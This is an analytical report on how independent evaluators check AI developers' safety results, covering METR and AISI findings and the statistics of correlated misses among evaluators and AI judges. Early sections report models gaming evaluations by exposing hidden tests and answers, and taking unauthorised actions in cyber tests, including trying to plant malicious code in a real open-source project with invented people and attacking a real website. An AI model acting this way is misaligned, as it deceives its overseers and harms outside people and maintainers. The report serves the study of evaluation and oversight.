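METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

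METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts where Sol cheated gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable time horizon for Sol.

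All three rules for scoring cheating have problems. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding an answer left accessible. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. The right rule also depends on the danger in question. Finding a flaw in the test may be weak evidence that a model can do AI research, but it is close to what a hacker does.

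METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Using this evidence was sensible, but relying on OpenAI's scores made the parallel check partly sequential. A reader who treats METR's conclusion as entirely separate from OpenAI's will count some of OpenAI's evidence twice.

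AISI has had the same problem. In July 2026 it announced that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. METR's definition differs slightly and includes exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a difference between the two organisations' rates might have little to do with the model.

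### Actions that nobody authorised

Parallel tests sometimes reveal behaviour that neither party set out to measure. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

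The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35, but these figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In other runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. These faults don't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

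Neither developer seems to have published a rate of its own for the same challenge. OpenAI (2026) describes Sol's two actions the same way, but it learned of them from AISI, so its account is not independent confirmation. OpenAI also says that AISI's instructions listed several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

OpenAI also describes an incident at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cyber abilities. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into that website. Running a separate test thus carries risks that reading the developer's transcripts would not.

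OpenAI and AISI both measured unauthorised actions by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when it faces a hard or impossible cyber task. AISI built a simulation in which a model could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a target depends on. AISI found that Astra carried out these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, and TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates.

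| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and far more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be correct because the tests involve different situations. But AISI's result weakens the broader claim in OpenAI's system card that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also had evidence for this claim from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

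One plausible explanation is that OpenAI tested for a failure it had already seen and was trying to fix, while AISI tried a situation where the fix didn't work as well. Astra might also have recognised one test as a test more often than the other. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who only checked OpenAI's 0% result, however carefully, could have missed what AISI found. This is probably the best example so far of what a parallel check can add.

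### Developers testing each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 make up facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some settings, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

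A rival developer has skills and computing power that few nonprofits can match, so it should be better at elicitation. It may still know little about getting the best from another company's model, and it has a stake in the result. Each company could compare the other's models with its own, but neither seems to have published its own models' scores on the other's tests. The exchange therefore showed how the models differed but did not check any figure either developer had reported.

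### Time and access

Outside evaluators often have very little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got four, even though it had reduced the scope of its work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) contrasts this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, which says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

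A short deadline makes an evaluator more likely to miss a danger than to report one that doesn't exist, because most of the work that gets cut is elicitation. A small budget has the same effect. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra, which covered six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, cost about $358,000. An evaluator that could afford only a few runs might have picked the wrong harness or setting.

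The Frontier Model Forum adds that few people are both skilled at elicitation and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as biology. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality. A parallel check by a weak evaluator can be worse than a careful review of the developer's tests, particularly if the check finds no problems and the company then cites that result as confirmation.

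Some questions can be answered only with the developer's records, however much time and money an evaluator has. One is how the developer trained its model. Another, from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are simply learning to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

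METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on nonpublic information, although METR says the company's review did not change any of its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement between developer and evaluator is most informative when they used different methods and either could easily have got a different answer, as in the tests of Astra's cyber ability. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for Sol. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tried a version with flaws from the previous three months, where Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. Irregular used its own tasks, including attacks on current software and hardware in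 which nobody had planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges, but no success on the hardest group, called Elite. Both sets of results support the conclusion that Astra was a large step forward, and an error in OpenAI's benchmark would not explain Irregular's findings.

ARC Prize ran the test itself, so its 99.9% result is good evidence that OpenAI reported its score accurately. But the two harnesses use similar settings and the same games, so the agreement adds little evidence of what Astra can do outside those games.

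Agreement that a model is safe requires more careful interpretation. If the hypothetical developer's 40 tests and the evaluator's 30 are all too easy to reveal the danger, both parties will report a safe model, even if they shared no data. The value of their agreement as evidence depends on how likely the evaluator would have been to find the danger if the developer had missed it.

Suppose an outsider reads the developer's report and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. An evaluator with four days and a basic harness might detect such a danger only 20% of the time. If the evaluator finds nothing, and we ignore false alarms, the outsider's estimate should fall only to about 8%. If the evaluator had enough time and skill to detect the danger 80% of the time, the same result would lower the estimate to about 2%.

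## How much does a second check add?

How often a pair of checks misses a problem depends on how good each check is, whether the two tend to miss the same problems, and how their results are combined, such as whether one warning is enough.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's models have 100 real safety problems, such as different ways to get a model to help with a break-in. The developer's tests miss 30 of them, and an outside evaluator working alone would miss 40. These numbers are invented, but the evaluator is often the weaker of the two.

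### Either warning, or both

We assume for now that the misses are independent, so the evaluator is no more likely to miss a problem because the developer missed it. The developer misses 30 problems, and the evaluator misses 40% of those, so 12 escape both checks. If a warning from either party counts, the second check reduces the number of missed problems from 30 to 12, even though the evaluator is worse at finding problems than the developer. In general, if the developer misses a share *a* and the evaluator misses a share *b*, the share that escapes both checks is *ab*.

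Now suppose the evaluator looks only at what the developer flagged, and a warning stands only if the evaluator confirms it. The developer flags 70 problems and the evaluator confirms 60% of them, so 42 stay flagged. The other 58 escape, including 30 that the developer missed and 28 that the evaluator wrongly dismissed. In general, the share of problems that escape is *a* + *b* − *ab*, where *a* is the developer's miss rate and *b* is the evaluator's. Under this rule, the second check nearly doubles the number of escapes, from 30 to 58.

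Sequential checks don't have to work this way. If the evaluator examines only the 70 flagged problems and can't cancel any warnings, 30 problems escape, as they would without the evaluator. If it instead examines everything the developer cleared, it can find 18 of the 30 missed problems, so 12 escape, the same number as when both parties test everything separately. Going second is therefore not a disadvantage in itself, and it saves the evaluator from finding the same 70 problems again. Examining a random sample of the cleared results would save more work but find proportionally fewer problems.

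However, this works only if the evaluator can find 60% of what the developer missed. If it has only the developer's transcripts, its miss rate on abilities that need a better harness may be close to 100%, whatever its miss rate on other abilities.

### The effect on false alarms

A rule that misses fewer problems also produces more false alarms. Suppose the models have 100 harmless features that a tester could mistake for problems. The developer wrongly flags 10% of them and the evaluator 20%, again independently. If a warning from either one counts, there are 28 false alarms: ten from the developer and another 18 from the evaluator, which flags 20% of the remaining 90. If both must flag the same feature, there are two.

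| Rule | Escapes among 100 real problems | False alarms among 100 harmless features |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 30 | 10 |
| Either warning counts | 12 | 28 |
| Both must warn | 58 | 2 |

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same trade-off in decisions about which projects to accept. In what they call a hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it likes to a higher one, so a project needs the approval of both. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept a project, even if the other has rejected it. If each bureau or firm has a probability *p* of accepting a particular project, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

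These names are easy to mix up because they depend on what "accepting" means. If it means treating a suspected problem as real, a system that acts on either warning is a polyarchy, and one that requires confirmation is a hierarchy. If it means releasing a model, the names switch, and a system that lets either party block release is a hierarchy because both must approve. A company could truthfully claim to have a two-stage review whether it requires two approvals before releasing a model, which is cautious, or two warnings before delaying one, which is the opposite.

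Sah and Stiglitz also describe the polyarchy's two firms as in parallel, although each sees a project only if the other has not already accepted it. Their term refers to how the decisions combine, not where the evidence comes from. An evaluator that re-examines everything the developer cleared could therefore be working in parallel in their sense, even if all its evidence came from the developer.

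Whether it is better to accept either warning or require both depends on how common real problems are and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose there are 1,000 suspicious features and only 20 are real problems. Accepting either warning finds about nine more real problems than requiring both, but causes about 255 more false alarms. It is the better rule only if a missed problem is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true of a flaw that could contribute to a catastrophe, but it may not be true of a minor bug. Sah and Stiglitz similarly find that the polyarchy does relatively better at selecting projects as good projects become more common or more valuable.

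The error rates may also change with the rule. Sah and Stiglitz note that how an organisation arranges its decisions affects which errors people make and how those errors combine. An evaluator who knows that its warning alone will delay a release may want stronger evidence before giving one, which would raise its miss rate above 40%. A developer who expects the evaluator to catch its mistakes may test less carefully.

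### When both miss the same problems

So far the misses have been independent, which is rarely true in practice. The usual way to describe how far they coincide is a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the misses are independent and rises as they coincide more often. The share of problems that both parties miss is then

P(both miss) = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With miss rates of 30% and 40%, the square root is about 0.22. At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.12 + 0.11, so about 23 problems escape instead of 12. The evaluator finds only seven of the 30 problems that the developer missed, where an independent one would have found 18. At ρ = 0.8, it finds none of them. (The correlation can't go higher than this, because both parties can't miss more problems than the developer missed alone.)

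The evaluator misses 40 of the 100 problems in all these cases, so testing it on a standard set of problems would give the same result whether it was very useful to this developer or useless.

When both parties must warn, correlation instead reduces the number of escapes, from 58 to 47 at ρ = 0.5, because the evaluator more often recognises what the developer found. If the false alarms are correlated to the same degree, they fall from 28 to 22 when either warning counts and rise from two to eight when both must warn. Parties who make the same mistakes disagree less often, so the company's rule for settling disagreements matters less.

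The developer and the evaluator can miss the same problems even if they share no data, tools or staff, because some problems are hard for anyone to find. Suppose there are 100 problems, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. The developer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, while the evaluator misses 10% and 70%. Their overall miss rates are 30% and 40%, and within each group their misses are independent. On average, both miss 0.5 easy problems (50 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 17.5 hard ones (50 × 0.5 × 0.7), for a total of 18. If their misses were independent across all 100 problems, the average would be 12 (100 × 0.3 × 0.4).

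This reasoning goes back to Eckhardt and Lee (1985). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI models that write code and others that check it. The rate of escapes is the product of the two average error rates plus their covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Ghanem proposes measuring the effect by dividing the actual rate of escapes by the rate expected if the errors were independent. In the example above, this ratio is 18/12, or 1.5.

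The ratio can also be below 1. If the evaluator missed 60% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, its overall miss rate would still be 40%, but only eight problems would escape both checks. A second check that concentrates on the problems the developer tends to miss can therefore catch more than an independent one. The evaluator would need some idea of the developer's weaknesses, which it could get, for example, by reading about the developer's methods.

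### Shared causes and extra evaluators

Two parties may also miss a problem for the same reason, such as a faulty test set or an AI judge that they both use. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a standard engineering model of such failures to describe audits of AI agents.

In the model, a shared cause makes every party miss a given problem with probability γ. Otherwise, each party misses it independently with probability *q*. Each party's total miss rate is therefore γ + (1 − γ)*q*, and the probability that *k* parties all miss the problem is γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ. Adding parties shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves γ unchanged. For example, if a shared test set makes everyone miss the same 5% of problems, a hundred evaluators using it will together still miss at least 5%.

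Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example in which each party misses 10% of problems and the correlation between their misses is about 0.44, a value they take from measurements of AI judges. If shared causes explain the whole correlation, they account for about 46% of each party's misses. In a safety standard for programmable electronics, the expected share is between 0.5% and 5% when engineers build the redundant parts differently from each other.

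But the correlation might arise because some problems are harder to find than others, without any single cause that makes everyone miss them. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate this case, with the same miss rate and the same correlation between any two parties. The table shows the share of problems that every party misses, with figures added for fully independent parties.

| Parties checking | Independent misses | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
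|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | almost 0% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Comparing the developer with one evaluator can't show whether they miss the same problems because of a common cause or because some problems are harder to find, since both explanations predict the same result. A third party would catch almost none of the problems the first two missed if there is a common cause, but about a third of them if difficulty varies. Finding out which is true requires comparing at least three parties. Until then, a company that wants another evaluator would do better to choose one with different tests and tools than a team that works like the first.

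A common summary of this problem is the effective number of independent evaluators, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of evaluators and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, two evaluators count as about 1.3 independent ones, ten count as about 1.8, and no number of them counts as more than two. The formula comes from survey sampling and describes how precisely a group's average error rate can be estimated from its members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact only if the members' errors vary equally, which in practice means that their error rates are similar.

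Groups with the same effective number of independent parties can miss different shares of problems. In both correlated columns of the table, nine parties count as exactly two independent ones. Two truly independent parties would miss 1% of problems. The nine miss 0.94% if difficulty varies, but 4.64% if there is a common cause.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would report only 5.9% of the faults that the agent missed and the audit could in principle detect. This figure comes from stated assumptions, not measurements. They assume that shared causes account for 90% of the misses when a second agent comes from the same model family, which gives that agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault that the first missed. They also assume a 60% chance that the internal team reports what the second agent catches, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%.

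With other values that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider, the figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human team finds through its own tests. It supports the claim that a second agent of the same family may add little, but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander say, it is not evidence of how well real internal audits work.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone audited AI models. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, a majority will hardly ever fail on the same input.

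Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and the same 15 examples but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program they had reason to trust.

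The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. With independent failures at such low rates, eight programs would almost never fail together in a million tests. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts were most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

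Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent shared faults. If the same is true of safety testing, a separate office or a different programming language won't make an evaluator's misses independent of the developer's.

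The result matters most where people treat agreement as a sign of safety. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and switches the signals to red if their outputs differ. This works well when only one program fails, but if both make the same mistake, the signals stay green. Similarly, if a developer and an evaluator both miss the same danger, their agreement can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

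In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages and got 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

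Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. A correlation could be calculated for 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

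Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three with majority voting, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. But the average makes voting look somewhat better than it is, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can always outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because voting doesn't help when two of the three programs contain the same mistake.

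The replication used only one programming problem, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs in five languages, with three kinds of prompt. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt.

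The programmers in these experiments wrote programs, whereas evaluators try to find dangers. The closest comparison is probably the specification, which all the programmers had to accept. Some of the shared failures in the replication came from an ambiguous passage in it. An evaluator that adopts the developer's definition of a dangerous capability likewise risks sharing the developer's failures.

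### AI judges that err together

Developers and evaluators increasingly use AI models to read transcripts and score answers. If both use AI judges, the judges could make the same mistakes, which would make the two checks less independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. This happened because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, since they marked some correct answers as wrong.

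In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of 1,000 examples. All nine were wrong together on 51 examples, but would have been on less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent errors would predict more than 99.9%.

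Some of these errors may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many examples on which people disagree. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 choose another, a model that gives the minority answer has hardly made a mistake. But the amount of disagreement among people explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli also found about two effective judges when the task was instead to choose the better of two responses.

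The largest recent models are more accurate, but their errors seem to coincide even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a much lower average correlation but were right only 63% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops.

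| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 10 judges from 5 open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Evidence is mixed on how much choosing judges from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main test, where the correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found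 that their errors were correlated too.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Choosing a pair of judges only for their low correlation can therefore let more errors through. By the formula for joint misses, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, will both be wrong on about 5% of cases. Two judges that are each wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.20, will both be wrong on about 16%.

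Treating correlated judges as independent can also make a result look more certain than it is. This can happen when ten judges each vote on 100 examples and an evaluator counts the votes as 1,000 separate observations. In one part of Hossain and colleagues' data, counting every vote separately made a difference statistically significant in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when they counted each example once. Similarly, an evaluator who reports that ten AI judges reviewed every transcript may have much less evidence than ten independent judges would provide.

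### Estimating what both missed

Two checks can sometimes be used to estimate how many problems both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the developer finds 20 problems and the evaluator finds 15, 10 of which the developer also found. The evaluator found half of the 20 problems the developer found. If those are typical, it presumably found about half of all the problems, so its 15 findings imply a total of about 30. Together they found 25 different problems (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unfound.

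The estimated total is the number of the developer's findings multiplied by the number of the evaluator's and divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Nogueira and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse. They know the number of tests and how many each program fails, so they can calculate how many shared failures to expect if the failures are independent.

The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If there really are 30 problems, the overlap could easily be eight or twelve by chance. An overlap of eight would suggest that about ten problems remain, and an overlap of twelve would suggest only two. The parties also have to agree on when two findings are the same problem, and they have to remove false alarms. If five of the evaluator's 15 findings were false alarms that the developer had not reported, the corrected estimate would be 20 problems in total, with none remaining.

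The method also needs a blind second check, because the overlap is informative only if the evaluator found those problems without help. Suppose the evaluator reads the developer's list, confirms all 20 problems and finds five new ones. The formula gives 20 × 25 / 20 = 25, which implies that no problems remain to be found. Now suppose the evaluator skips the known problems to save time, as the Frontier Model Forum's advice for adversarial testers would allow, and finds the same five new ones. The overlap is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero and gives no estimate. In both cases the two parties have found 25 different problems, as in the original example, but the overlap now depends on how the evaluator used the list. Even an evaluator that tries to ignore the list may be influenced by it.

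A blind check still underestimates the total if both parties tend to miss the same problems. Suppose there are another 20 problems that neither can find because both use the same inadequate harness. Their lists would be unchanged, with 20 and 15 problems and ten in common, so the estimate would still be 30. But the true total would be 50, and 25 problems would remain instead of five.

The formula also underestimates the total when the correlation is less extreme. In the example with 100 real problems, independent checks would find 70 and 60, with 42 in common, and the formula would correctly give 100. At a correlation of 0.5, the overlap rises to about 53. The estimated total falls to 79, of which the two parties have found 77. A company that trusted this estimate would think only two problems remained, when there were 23.

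## Does seeing the developer's result bias the second check?

The capture-recapture estimate works only if the evaluator is blind to the developer's findings. But blinding slows an audit and keeps useful information from the evaluator. When an audit doesn't use this estimate, whether blinding is worthwhile depends on how much seeing the developer's result distorts the second check.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's later estimates to stay too close to a first one, even when they have good reason to move further away. Suppose an evaluator knows that the developer's model solved 12 of 40 cyber tasks and fell below the threshold. If the evaluator's own harness gives a score of 20, the evaluator may spend a day looking for mistakes in the harness. It might not have looked at all if the score had been 12.

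*The Competence Shadow* describes three ways in which a first analysis can affect a reviewer. First, it can narrow the search, because a reviewer who has read 40 tests about finding flaws in programs starts to equate that with cyber danger. Second, it can shift effort towards confirming the first analysis, since checking 40 transcripts has a clear end point, unlike looking for an unknown danger. Third, it can make a lone dissent harder to sustain, because a reviewer who finds something new has to wonder why a better-informed party missed it, whereas one who finds the same things as the first party feels confirmed.

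### A model of serial and independent review

Umair Siddique's paper expresses these effects as formulas. The formulas describe safety engineers who review hazard analyses written by AI, such as a list of ways a care robot could injure an elderly person at home. Applying them to evaluators who read a developer's report is an analogy.

In Siddique's example, the AI finds 65% of the hazards and an engineer working alone would find 85%. If the engineer reads the AI's analysis first, Siddique multiplies the engineer's ability to find other hazards by 0.8 for the narrower search, 0.3 for the effort left after verification, 0.7 for the share of dissenting findings the engineer keeps, and 0.6 because managers who see an AI finish in minutes tend to shorten the schedule. The product is about a tenth of the original ability. The engineer therefore finds about 9% of the hazards the AI missed, instead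 of 85%, and the total rises only from 65% to 68%.

If the engineers and the AI instead work independently and then pool their findings, the expected share of hazards found is

1 − ρ*s* − (1 − ρ)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *m*),

where *h* is the share an engineer finds alone, *m* is the AI's share and *k* is the number of engineers. The term ρ*s* represents blind spots that everyone shares, which Siddique sets at 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. This gives his figure of 88%, but for three engineers, while the 68% is for one. With equal numbers of engineers, the formulas give:

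| Arrangement | One engineer | Three engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers read the AI's analysis first | 68% | 73% |
| Engineers and AI work independently | 84% | 88% |

Most of the gap remains, but the independent arrangement with one engineer now comes out slightly below the 85% that the engineer would find alone. That can't be right, because adding the AI's findings doesn't remove any of the engineer's. The error arises because Siddique includes the shared blind spots in the formula for independent work but not in the 85%.

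The same inconsistency affects his highest figure, 90%, for an engineer who works alone first and then asks the AI what is missing. The formula for that figure leaves out shared blind spots. If they were also left out for one engineer and the AI working independently, that arrangement would reach 95%, so the model gives no good reason to prefer either arrangement. Siddique also says that reading the AI's analysis first does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards, but this is an arithmetic slip, and his formula gives about 84%.

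All the factors are illustrative, and Siddique says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The factor of 0.3 matters most, since it alone lowers the total by about 17 percentage points. Using it assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% as much. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because people usually find the easy things first.

The comparison with an unaided engineer doesn't apply to audits either, because the developer will test its model whatever the evaluator does. In the earlier example, the developer missed 30 of 100 problems, and an independent evaluator would have found 18 of those 30. With Siddique's factors, an evaluator who read the report first would find only about two of them. The audit would then be nearly useless, but it would not leave the company worse informed unless the evaluator can cancel warnings.

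### Dependence levels from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have had to put numbers on this problem for decades, because power plants often rely on one worker to check another. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method called THERP, which sorts the dependence between two human actions into five levels. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, give the equations. If a checker working independently would miss an error with probability *b*, the probability of missing it after the first person has made it is:

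| Dependence | Formula | If *b* is 10% | Missed by both, if the first person misses 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *b* | 10% | 3 |
| Low | (1 + 19*b*)/20 | 14.5% | 4.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*b*)/7 | 23% | 6.9 |
| High | (1 + *b*)/2 | 55% | 16.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30 |

At high dependence, for example, the checker in effect copies the first person half the time and works independently the other half, so someone who would catch nine out of ten errors when working independently catches fewer than half.

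The analyst uses judgment to choose the level of dependence. Dependence increases when two tasks are close in time and place, and when the people doing them are similar in status, training and responsibility. When one person checks another's work, Swain and Guttmann consider zero dependence very unusual and complete dependence unlikely. They admit that much of the handbook rests on their own expertise, because good data on human error in power plants were scarce.

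One of their examples is a man who checks his own tax return. If he immediately adds up the same column in the same way, dependence is high. If he adds it from bottom to top, dependence is low, though he may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and does the sums again without looking at the first attempt, the arithmetic is essentially independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again. Similarly, hiding the 40 scores from an evaluator helps prevent copied mistakes but does little if both parties misread the definition of a dangerous capability.

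Herberger and Boring object that the equations can conflict with probability theory. If the checker misses only 10 of 100 problems overall, it can miss at most 10 of the 30 that the first person missed, or 33%, not 16.5 or all 30. This objection assumes that the 10% is the checker's overall error rate. Swain and Guttmann define it as the error rate without dependence, so a dependent checker's overall rate can be higher. The distinction matters for anyone using the table for AI audits, because an evaluator's record from earlier audits may already include the effect of reading developers' reports.

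Herberger and Boring also want the method to cover negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. An operator who has failed to start one pump may take more care with the second. Likewise, an evaluator who spots a careless mistake in the developer's report may read the rest more suspiciously.

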